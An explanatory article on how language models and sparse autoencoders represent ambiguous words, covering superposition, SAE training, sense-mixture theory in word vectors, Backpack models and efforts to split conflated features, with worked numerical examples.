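# Word senses and sparse features in language models: one feature or several, and what mixed activation says about uncertainty

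## Ambiguous words, activations and sparse features

The word *space* means one thing in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and another in "The space between his teeth". Each meaning is a word sense, and most common words have several. People usually infer the right one from the surrounding words without noticing the ambiguity. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) receives the same string of letters in both sentences, and its predictions will be worse unless the surrounding words change how it processes that string.

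Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see how this happens. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds a model's internal state from a few active units out of many thousands. These units are called features, and some of them fire for only one sense of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used the two *space* sentences in a test of SAEs. When a feature for outer space fires, that does not by itself show that the model has read the word that way, and when features for two senses fire together, that does not by itself show that the model is unsure.

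### What counts as a sense

Linguists distinguish two ways for a word to have several meanings. In homonymy, the meanings are unrelated. *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) gives the example of *bank*, which can mean sloping land or a financial institution. In polysemy proper, the meanings are related, as when *honey* means the food or a beloved person. A single spelling can show both relations. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) gives the example of *school*, whose meanings as a building and an institution are related to each other but not to its meaning in *school of fish*.

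Polysemy is much more common than homonymy, and *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) notes that most words have it to some degree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a continuum between the two, on which it is hard to apply any consistent criterion for separating them. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) points out that WordNet, the standard electronic list of word senses, does not mark the difference.

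According to *Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing* (2015), dictionaries list almost the same number of meanings for a homonym like *bank*, but differ on the small, overlapping senses of a polysemous word. The paper treats a polysemous word as still expressing one coherent concept, and a homonym without enough context as a probabilistic mixture of separate meanings.

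The disagreement is partly editorial, since some lexicographers are "lumpers", who treat two slightly different patterns of use as one meaning, and others are "splitters", who list them separately. *I don't believe in word senses* adds that each dictionary has a particular audience, and that buyers expect a list of discrete meanings whether or not the language contains one. Kilgarriff concludes in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* that a set of senses exists only relative to some human purpose. Psychologists have a similar dispute. In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen (2023) contrast theories in which the mind keeps a separate entry for each meaning with theories in which meaning varies continuously, and they propose hybrids of the two. In *Polysemy*, Haber and Poesio (2024) survey evidence from several disciplines and find that it rules out simple,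 universal answers about how people represent words with several related meanings.

When features are scored against a list of senses, the result depends on how finely the list divides them. Minegishi and colleagues use labels that give "space" the same sense in "They stopped at an open space in the jungle" and "The space between his teeth". A finer list could reasonably separate a clearing from a gap between teeth. The same SAE, with one feature for clearings and another for narrow gaps, would then look wrong by the coarser list and right by the finer one.

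### From token to residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Space* is a single token in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many studies of this kind still use, so the word starts with the same vector in both sentences, apart from an added component for its position.

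What happens next is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. At every token position there is a vector that starts out as the token's own, and each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The layers come in pairs: an attention layer, then an MLP layer (a bank of simple units, the neurons, that works on one position at a time). After any number of layers, the state at a position is

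x = starting vector + sum of all attention outputs so far + sum of all MLP outputs so far.

This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in GPT-2 small) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

Context enters through attention, because only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head computes

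h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, the weight A_ij sets how much position i takes from position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads there and how it writes the result. A head that gives weight to *astronauts* could in this way add something about spaceflight to the vector for *space*. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers at all. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so it would treat every *space* alike.

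GPT-type models process text from left to right. In the teeth sentence, only *The* comes before *space*, so the activation at *space* cannot reflect the later clue, *teeth*. An experimenter therefore has to choose sentences where the clue comes first, or repeat the word after the sentence and take the vector there.

When the context contains a clue to a word's sense, the clue does affect the word's vector. *RAW-C* (2021) reports tests of two early models, ELMo and BERT, on pairs such as "He saw the furry bat" and "He saw the wooden bat". Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the word's two vectors, separated same-sense from different-sense pairs but barely separated homonyms from words with related senses. So the vectors carried information about sense, but little about the distinction linguists draw between these kinds of ambiguity.

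### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these are called polysemantic. Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be the exception. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

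*Polysemantic* is easily confused with *polysemous*. Minegishi and colleagues call a word polysemous if it has several meanings (in this literature the term usually covers homonyms too) and a neuron or feature polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests is polysemantic, even though no ambiguous word connects them. It is harder to say whether a unit that fires on *bank* in both meanings is polysemantic, because it could be responding to two unrelated things or just to the token *bank*.

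Superposition is a leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in its vector space, so its state at any moment is a weighted sum of directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but many more at nearly right angles. In superposition, a network uses more directions than it has dimensions, which causes interference. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, a strength of 5 along one shows up as 0.5 along the other, even when the other property is absent. Interference stays low as long as the properties are sparse, meaning rarely present, because properties that interfere then seldom occur together.

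Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks with artificial data. One network had only two dimensions for five properties. When the properties were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were sparse, meaning each was usually absent, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. They caution that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They call the properties "features", but that word is also used for the units of an SAE, which need not match anything in the model, so *direction* is a safer word for what the model itself represents.

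Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A but splits its probability evenly over three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training for prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

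### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is an attempt to recover the separate directions. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its internal vectors, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions. The language model itself does not change. In the notation of Minegishi and colleagues, an encoder takes the vector x and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

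and a decoder turns the result back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry f_i(x) belongs to one feature. It is the feature's activation, a non-negative number that gives the strength with which the feature fires. The matching column of W_dec, written d_i, is the feature's direction. The SAE thus expresses the state as x ≈ b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i, with most of the terms equal to zero. (Much of the literature also calls x itself an activation, which can confuse a newcomer.)

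Training minimises the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sparsity term is the sum of all the activations times a constant λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. An SAE could lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every d_i to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each d_i at one.

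The width of an SAE is its total number of features, and L0 is the number active on a given token, which studies usually report as an average. The default SAE of Minegishi and colleagues has 24,576 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Width also affects which features appear. A larger SAE may replace one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting) or leave a general feature inactive where a more specific one activates instead (feature absorption).

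Three choices of σ are common. ReLU keeps every positive number and sets the rest to zero. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and needs no sparsity term. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced to SAEs, keeps a number if it exceeds a threshold θ that the SAE learns for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

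The choice of σ affects which senses appear in a mixture. Suppose that on one token the encoder's raw score, before σ, is 0.9 for an outer-space feature and 0.2 for a gap feature. Under ReLU both fire. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3, only the outer-space feature does. Under TopK the gap feature fires if fewer than k features score higher on that token, whatever those features are about. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate their threshold by noting that when the thing a feature detects is absent, the raw score is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets false positives through. A weakly active second sense in a ReLU SAE may be just such a false positive.

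The loss contains no reference to words or meanings. Features get names such as "outer space" only after training. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers collect examples on which a feature fires and ask a language model what the examples have in common. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

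The logit lens is another way to describe a vector in words. It applies the model's unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, or to the direction of a single feature, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. When Minegishi and colleagues applied it to the feature most active on *space* in each sentence, the top tokens were *flight*, *plane* and *shuttle* for the astronaut sentence and *Layout*, *occupied* and *spaces* for the teeth sentence.

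Results like this one raise two questions. Can a feature fire where a word has one sense and not where it has another? And if features for two senses of *space* fire on the same token, does this show that the model is uncertain which one is meant, or could it also happen when the reading is already settled?

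## How one vector can hold several senses

Before transformers, most language systems gave each word a single fixed vector, the same in every sentence. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learned these vectors, often called word embeddings, from a large corpus, and words with similar neighbours ended up with similar vectors. *Tie* had one vector to cover a piece of clothing, a drawn match and a strip that holds cables together. Many researchers thought that this blurred the meanings beyond recovery. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the meanings are still there, added together:

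v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

Here v_tie1 is the vector that the clothing sense would have if English spelled it as a separate word, and the α's are weights.

### Why the weights follow frequency

The argument starts from a simple model of text. At each point in a text there is a topic, which the model represents as a vector c in the same space as the word vectors. The topic drifts slowly, so neighbouring words share nearly the same c. Given the topic, a word w appears with probability

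Pr[w | c] ∝ exp(c · v_w)

which favours words whose vectors point the same way as c. If c points towards clothing, *shoe* and *jacket* become likely, and so does *tie*.

Suppose a reader sees the words but has to guess the topic. If topics follow a Gaussian distribution, and with an approximation for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the best guess from a whole window of words is a fixed matrix times the average of their vectors. The best guess from the single word w is another fixed matrix times v_w. The guess from w alone must also equal the mean of the full-window guesses, taken over all the windows that contain w. Solving for v_w gives

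v_w ≈ A · E[average word vector in the window | w is in the window]

where the matrix A is the same for every word.

The windows around *tie* are simply the windows around its clothing sense pooled with those around its other senses. An average over the pool is the average for each sense, weighted by the number of windows that sense contributes, and multiplying by A leaves these weights alone. For a word whose two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, this gives

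v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁+f₂) · v_s1 + f₂/(f₁+f₂) · v_s2

As an invented example, take a corpus in which 60% of the uses of *tie* concern matches, 30% clothing and 10% cables. The formula gives

v_tie ≈ 0.6 v_match + 0.3 v_clothing + 0.1 v_cable

and *tie* keeps this vector in every sentence, including one about a silk tie.

### Tests with merged words

Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words because nobody has the true vector for each sense of a real word like *tie*. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of both words in a pair with a single invented word, and trained a vector for it while keeping the other words' vectors fixed. The vectors of the two original words serve as the true sense vectors. In a 2016 version of the paper, the merged word's vector lay very close to the plane through the two originals, with an average cosine of 0.97 (1 would put it exactly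 in the plane). In the final version, they compared the trained vector with the formula's prediction. The cosine was about 0.9 when they merged few words and stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 merged pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

The weights fit the theory less well. In the 2016 experiment, the more common word had a weight of about 1 and the rarer one about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of their frequencies. If one word is ten times as common as the other, the experimental formula gives weights of about 1 and 0.5, while the derivation gives 0.91 and 0.09. The experimental fit was also loose, with a correlation of 0.67 between the rarer word's weight and −log r. Arora and colleagues welcome the extra weight on the rare sense because it helps that sense stand out from the noise. Rarer senses still get smaller weights, but a sense's weight doesn't directly measure its share of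 the corpus.

For real ambiguous words, they used a cruder test. They built a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector came to the best weighted sum of these. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of word vector. This is far above chance, since a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the best weighted sum of three others. Still, a cosine of 0.73 leaves almost half of the vector's squared length unexplained. Some of that may be because the sense vectors are rough, each built from about a paragraph of text.

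### Getting the senses back

Knowing that a vector is a sum does not tell anyone what the parts are, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues added the requirement that different words share their parts: the clothing sense of *tie* should use the same direction as *trousers* and *blouse*. They took the vectors of about 60,000 words and searched for about 2,000 shared directions, which they call atoms of discourse, such that each word is a sum of at most five:

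v_w = Σ_j α_w,j A_j + noise

This technique is called sparse coding. An SAE works in much the same way, with its feature directions as the atoms A_j and its activations as the weights.

The five atoms for *tie* capture only three of its senses. One lies near *trousers*, *blouse* and *waistcoat*, and another near *wires* and *cables*. Two share the sporting sense: one is near *season*, *teams* and *league*, the other near *scoreline*, *goalless* and *equaliser*. The fifth, near *operatic* and *soprano*, matches no sense of the word, a mistake the algorithm often makes in the last atom or two. The number of atoms doesn't indicate how many senses *tie* has, because five is the limit for every word. Arora and colleagues tried varying the limit with a word's frequency and got no improvement. Raising it brought in further senses along with many atoms that matched none.

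They did not publish the weights for *tie*, but *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives weights for the fixed vector of *apple*. Mobile devices and IT have a weight of 0.22, fruit has 0.16, organism 0.11 and dessert 0.09, and a catch-all part takes the remaining 0.42. Technology has the largest weight of any named part, but fruit, organism and dessert all belong to the apple that people eat, and together they come to 0.36. Comparing senses therefore requires deciding which parts to add up.

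Arora and colleagues devised a test, which they call the police lineup, to find out whether the atoms hold usable information about senses. It uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses and describes each sense with eight related words. The algorithm receives one word and 20 candidate senses, some of them from other words, and has to pick out the senses that belong to the word. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. The algorithm needed the word's full vector as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are far too few to cover all the senses in WordNet.

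In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2018) replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder of 1,000 units, which they trained on the fixed vectors of 15,000 words. To check whether people could make sense of a unit, they showed annotators its four strongest words and one that didn't belong, which guessing would identify 20% of the time. Annotators found the intruder for 68% of the units built from GloVe vectors and 75% of those built from word2vec, against 23% and 26% for the dimensions of the original vectors.

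The results for *remote* depend on the starting vectors. With word2vec, the three strongest units for the word concern villages, poor mountainous places, and buttons and passwords. With GloVe, all three concern regions and landscapes, and none represents the remote-control sense. The strengths of these units also don't reliably indicate how common each sense is, because training includes a penalty that pushes every activation towards 0 or 1.

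### When the vector depends on the sentence

A transformer starts with the fixed vector and changes it from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues studied these changes in BERT, a 2018 model that uses the context on both sides of a word. They applied sparse coding to the vectors from all 12 layers together so that they could follow one direction through the layers. Direction 30 responds to the word *left*. At layer 0, its strongest examples mixed "left his family" with "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 2 most were about leaving, and by layer 4 all were.

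Yun and colleagues then used the strength of direction 30 alone to distinguish *left* as a verb from its other uses in sentences from the Brown corpus, which is hand-labeled for part of speech. At layer 4 this gave an F-score of 96.5 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of picks that are right with the share of cases found. A BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging reached 96.3. Direction 30's score is very good for a single number per word, but the labels are coarser than senses. "He left America" and "what was left of this tropical depression" both contain a form of the verb *leave*, though a dictionary would list departing and remaining as separate senses.

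A test over many words came from Berend (2020), in *Sparsity Makes Sense*. Berend ran a larger BERT over SemCor, a corpus in which annotators have marked 226,036 words with their WordNet sense, and used sparse coding to write each word's vector as a non-negative sum of directions from a dictionary of 3,000. The next step was to measure how closely each direction b goes with each sense s:

φ(b, s) = max(0, log[p(b,s) / (p(b) p(s))]) / (−log p(b,s))

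The probabilities come from summing b's weights over all words labeled s. The score is zero if b and s occur together no more often than chance, and it approaches one if they always occur together. To label a new word, the method multiplies each active direction's weight by its φ for each candidate sense, adds up the products for that sense, and chooses the sense with the highest total.

Trained on SemCor and extra data from WordNet's definitions, this method reached an F-score of 78.8 on 7,253 test words from five standard benchmarks. It reached 75.7 with SemCor alone. An earlier method, which averages BERT's ordinary vectors for each sense and also draws on WordNet's definitions, had reached 75.4. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense, without looking at the sentence, gives 65.2. Since that already gets about two thirds of the words right, a method could score well overall and still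 do poorly on rare senses.

Berend's result shows that the sparse directions carry a lot of information about sense, but not that each sense has its own direction. On average, a word had between about 15 and 50 active directions, depending on the layer and the size of the dictionary, and the method adds up the evidence from all of them. The method also relies heavily on the labelled corpus. When Berend left out φ and averaged the sparse vectors for each sense instead, the scores were clearly lower.

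In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) found that the vectors in every layer of four small BERT models were closer to sparse sums than their control data were. The starting vectors were the sparsest, and the number of active directions grew with depth before falling again in the last layers. In Yun and colleagues' somewhat larger BERT, the reading of *left* became clearer over the early layers. If both patterns hold in the same model, a word can gain active directions even as its sense becomes clearer, presumably because the model is also adding information about grammar, topic and much else.

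These experiments are early, and an F-score from a 2018 model doesn't show how well current models tell senses apart. The method has also changed from sparse coding, which solves a new optimisation problem for every vector, to SAEs, whose encoders compute all the activations in one pass. This helps make dictionaries with millions of features practical.

### A model with built-in sense vectors

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, took the opposite route and designed a model around the weighted sum. In a Backpack, every word x in the vocabulary has k fixed vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)_k, which they call sense vectors. Usually k is 16. The state from which the model predicts the next token is

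o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

This sum runs over all the words x_j so far and all the sense vectors ℓ of each. An ordinary transformer computes the non-negative weights α from the text. Context can change only these weights, so a word's sense vectors are the same in every context.

The model predicts text better with several vectors per word. In one comparison, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. The largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, performed about as well as a transformer with 124 million.

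Hewitt and colleagues stress that sense vectors, despite their name, are not word senses. For *science*, one vector favours *fiction* and *denial* as continuations, another *replication*, another *settled* and another *experiments*, though all of these fit the same dictionary sense. Some vectors have a similar effect across many words. Vector 3 favours whatever tends to come right after the word, such as *cutter* after *pizza*, and vector 10 carries a gender stereotype for many job titles. In prompts about people such as nurses and CEOs, the more likely of *he* and *she* was on average 4.34 times as likely as the other, and deleting vector 10 of the job title reduced this ratio to 2.88. Vector 10 clearly affects the model's predictions, but it isn't a dictionary sense of *nurse*.

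For each ℓ, the weights sum to one over the positions in the text, not over the 16 vectors of one word. A weight of 0.8 on vector 3 of *science* means that *science* supplies most of what the model takes from the number-3 vectors of all the words so far. It does not mean that the model assigns an 80% probability to any reading of *science*. Several vectors of the same word can have high weights at once.

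Hewitt and colleagues left open whether Backpacks would work at larger scales. Most later research on features instead uses SAEs trained on ordinary transformers, where the vectors that make up the sum are not fixed in advance.

### Frequency mixtures and contextual mixtures

The weights in a fixed vector can still help to interpret a sentence if something else supplies the context. Arora and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. If a is one of the atoms of the word w, then

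p(a | context, w) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | context) / p(a)

The first factor is how often w has this sense in general, estimated from the weights in w's fixed vector. The rest measures how much better the sense fits this context than it fits text in general.

The invented weights for *tie* were 0.6 for the match, 0.3 for clothing and 0.1 for cables. In "He loosened his silk tie", the context might make the match sense a tenth as likely as usual, clothing three times as likely and cables 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying the weights by these factors gives 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, so clothing is by far the most likely sense. In "They talked about the tie", the context favours no sense, and the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Here they represent uncertainty about what the sentence means, whereas in the fixed vector they only summarise the corpus and would be the same even if every sentence in it were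 clear.

A transformer's internal state can contain both kinds of mixture. The starting vector of *tie* is the same in every sentence, and it remains a term in the running sum that makes up the residual stream. Until later layers outweigh or cancel it, the match sense may show up on *tie* even in the sentence about silk. The mixed examples that Yun and colleagues found for *left* at layer 0 seem to be a case of this. An SAE trained on an early layer could therefore show two senses on a word that no reader would find ambiguous.

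In a later layer, a mixture is more likely to reflect an unsettled reading, but even there its proportions need not be probabilities. Arora and colleagues get probabilities because they apply Bayes' rule themselves. A transformer is trained only to predict text, and that training doesn't require the strengths of two readings to match their chances of being right.

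## Whether one feature can stand for one sense

A mixture of active features is a mixture of senses only if each feature stands for a sense. For a feature F to track sense S of a word W, it needs both sensitivity, which means that it fires when W means S, and selectivity, which means that it stays silent when W means something else. As rates:

sensitivity = P(F fires | W means S)

selectivity = P(F is silent | W means something else)

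A stronger definition adds a causal condition: changing F's activation must change how the model treats W, for example which words it predicts next.

Keeping the two rates apart helps because an F-score merges them and also depends on how common the sense is. For example, suppose a feature's sensitivity and selectivity are both 0.9. If S accounts for half of 1,000 uses of W, the feature fires on 450 of the 500 uses that mean S and on 50 of the other 500, for an F-score of 0.90. If S accounts for only a tenth, the feature fires on 90 of the 100 uses that mean S and on 90 of the other 900. The F-score drops to 0.64, although both rates are unchanged.

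Both rates involve only W, so a feature that fires on *bank* in the financial sense but never on *lender* would pass, and so would one that fires on every word of a text about finance. Passing makes F a sense feature of W, but it doesn't show that F represents the meaning. To represent the meaning, F must also fire on synonyms of W in sense S, since otherwise it tracks a word in a context, and it must not fire on words that only share the topic.

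Some features extend beyond one word. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that fires on *search*, *looking* and *quest*. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports one for electrical transformers that also fires on "why crgo core is used?", a question about the steel in a transformer's core that doesn't mention the device. The SAEs in the second paper work on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, so each feature describes the text rather than one word in it.

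### How features and senses line up

A single feature sometimes stands for a single sense. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) reports a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that fires on *Flash* as the name of Adobe's web software, and a separate one for a flash as a sudden event.

A feature may also fire on a word's spelling regardless of its sense. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature 1085 in its SAE, which fires on *short*, *SHORT* and other variants of the word. The description mentions only the word's form, so the feature would presumably fire whether *short* refers to a person's height or to a lack of money.

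In conflation, one feature covers two or more senses. An ordinary SAE that Levinson trained on Gemma has a feature that fires on *cookies* both as baked goods and as the data that websites store in a browser, but this could also be a feature for the spelling. Peng and colleagues found a clearer case in an SAE with 4,096 features, where one feature fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. It also fires on a question about the franchise's robots that doesn't contain the word, which a feature for the spelling would not do. In an SAE with 131,072 features, the three subjects have separate features.

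One sense can also have several features. When Levinson trained another SAE on Gemma by a different method, the web sense of *cookies* had two features, one for browser storage and tracking and one with more emphasis on data privacy. A researcher who looked at only one feature could miss some uses of the sense.

### Training conflated features apart

Levinson tries to prevent conflation by adding a training penalty for features whose directions can be rebuilt from a few shared directions, since such features may be blends. The method builds on work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second, smaller SAE on the feature directions of an ordinary one. They found that the direction of a feature for Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for *scientist*, *German* and *famous person*.

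For GPT-2 large, the main SAE has 20,480 features and the second one, the meta SAE, has 1,800. The meta SAE takes each feature direction d_i and approximates it with a few of its own directions. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find directions that many features share. If d̂_i is the approximation, the penalty for feature i is

p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a perfect approximation gives a penalty of 1 and a squared error of 0.5 gives about 0.61. The main SAE minimises its usual loss plus a constant, λ₂, times the average penalty. For ten steps the main SAE learns while the meta SAE stays fixed, which pushes each direction away from its approximation. For the next five steps the meta SAE learns to approximate the new directions, and then the cycle repeats.

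The table shows three words whose ordinary feature conflates senses, in Levinson's judgement, and the features that replace it under joint training. The fuzzing score measures how well a short description fits a feature. A language model reads the description and has to tell a real example from one in which random words replace those that activate the feature most. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0. The coefficient φ is the correlation between the new feature's firing and the ordinary one's.

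| Word and model | Ordinary feature (fuzzing score) | Features after joint training | Fuzzing score | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *too*, GPT-2 large | 2827 (0.727) | 4741: excess, "too hot" | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| | | 14213: also, "me too" | 0.174 | 0.799 |
| *cookies*, Gemma 2 9B | 52496 (0.493) | 7892: food | 0.548 | 0.741 |
| | | 29453: web tracking and storage | 0.345 | 0.875 |
| | | 34623: web, data privacy | 0.541 | 0.621 |
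| *flash*, Gemma 2 9B | 3387 (0.602) | 63365: sudden event | 0.363 | 0.857 |
| | | 34102: Adobe Flash | 0.725 | 0.173 |

The φ values show that *cookies* is not a clean split, although Levinson calls it one. For features that fire on only a tiny share of tokens, φ² is at most the share of the ordinary feature's firings on which the new feature also fires. The food feature must therefore fire on at least about 55% of the tokens that activate the ordinary feature, and web feature 29453 on at least about 77%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two features must fire together on at least roughly 30% of those tokens. This fits the description of feature 29453, which includes the words "weaker for food mentions". The same calculation gives a minimum overlap of 14% for *too* and zero for *flash*.

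The fuzzing scores are mixed as well. The new feature for *too* in the sense of "also" scores only 0.174. The ordinary feature scores 0.727 with a description that mentions only excess, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single sense. Levinson also relies on descriptions and firing patterns rather than text with annotated senses, and compares each new feature with a single ordinary SAE. Peng and colleagues note that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. Another ordinary SAE might therefore also have separated the senses of *cookies*.

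Across all features in GPT-2 large, joint training reduced the average size of φ between pairs of features by 7.5%. It raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of features scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE. But it also raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's own state with the jointly trained SAE's reconstruction increased prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. These results are for λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1. With λ₂ = 1, the reconstruction error rose by at least 13% and φ went up. The Gemma SAEs had not finished training, and Levinson treats those results as indicative only.

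The penalty also has no direct connection to word senses. It applies to a feature for Einstein because shared directions can rebuild that feature, even though the feature doesn't conflate two senses of any word.

### Two senses at different strengths

If feature 29453 fires strongly on web cookies and weakly on edible ones, a researcher could perhaps infer the sense from how strongly it fires. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues make a similar argument about neurons in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025). They recorded neuron activations while language models processed texts labelled by topic, such as sports, business or science. A neuron's activations for each topic formed roughly a bell curve, and the centre often differed between topics. Haider and colleagues assign each topic the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean.

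Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by setting neurons to zero only when their activation fell in the target topic's range. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify news, they did this for half the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy fell by 85 percentage points on the target topic and by 6 on the others. When they set the same neurons to zero regardless of activation strength, the drops were 87 and 16 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with the ranges and 66 without them, which suggests that the ranges overlap a great deal. They also found substantial overlap in GPT-2's early layers and in neurons that respond weakly to a topic.

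When a feature's activations for two senses overlap, strength alone doesn't determine which sense is meant. Suppose a feature's activation on *cookies* averages 2 for food and 5 for the web, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the two senses are equally common, the web sense has a probability of 82% at an activation of 4. If food is nine times as common, that probability falls to 33%. A middling activation also doesn't have to mean a reading between the two senses, since it could be a strong activation for food or a weak one for the web.

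*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to SAE features. It scored how well a unit's activations separate different concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For parts of speech, the average was 0.34 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 0.60 for the features of a wide SAE. But a unit that fires for only one concept automatically scores 1, so the higher average could come from such features rather than from features that distinguish several concepts by activation strength. Neither study tested word senses.

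A feature's weak activations, however, may not mark a second sense. Quirke and colleagues examined a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, that fires inside Python code documentation in the top 70% of its activation range. In the bottom 30%, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code. If these weak activations marked a second sense, the examples should have a meaning in common, but they don't.

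Another, simpler explanation for a feature firing weakly on the wrong sense is that a word's vector partly encodes the word itself in every context. If the word *cookies* alone adds 1 to a feature's score and a web context adds 3, the feature fires at 4 on a privacy notice and at 1 on a recipe. The weak activation on the recipe then reflects the spelling, and a threshold above 1 would remove it.

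Quirke and colleagues removed differences in strength by allowing only activations of 0 and 1. Most of their tests used transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The average feature became easier to describe, but the model's predictions worsened more when it used the binary transcoder's output than when it used an ordinary one's. Some binary features fired extremely often with no recognisable pattern, one of them on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. When features were weighted by how often they fired, the ordinary ones were slightly easier to describe on average.

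Quirke and colleagues call this a negative result and don't recommend the method for most purposes. They think the information in weak activations moved into the very frequent features, and they suspect that some polysemanticity will always remain. Their single run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, doesn't fit the negative result as well, because the features with activations of 0 and 1 scored higher even with the weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on the fuzzing test).

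### Why a silent feature proves little

The *transform* feature is an example of feature splitting. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. That is more stability than many researchers expect, because they think features keep getting narrower as SAEs grow. A conflated feature in a small SAE may therefore split in a larger one, while many others stay much the same.

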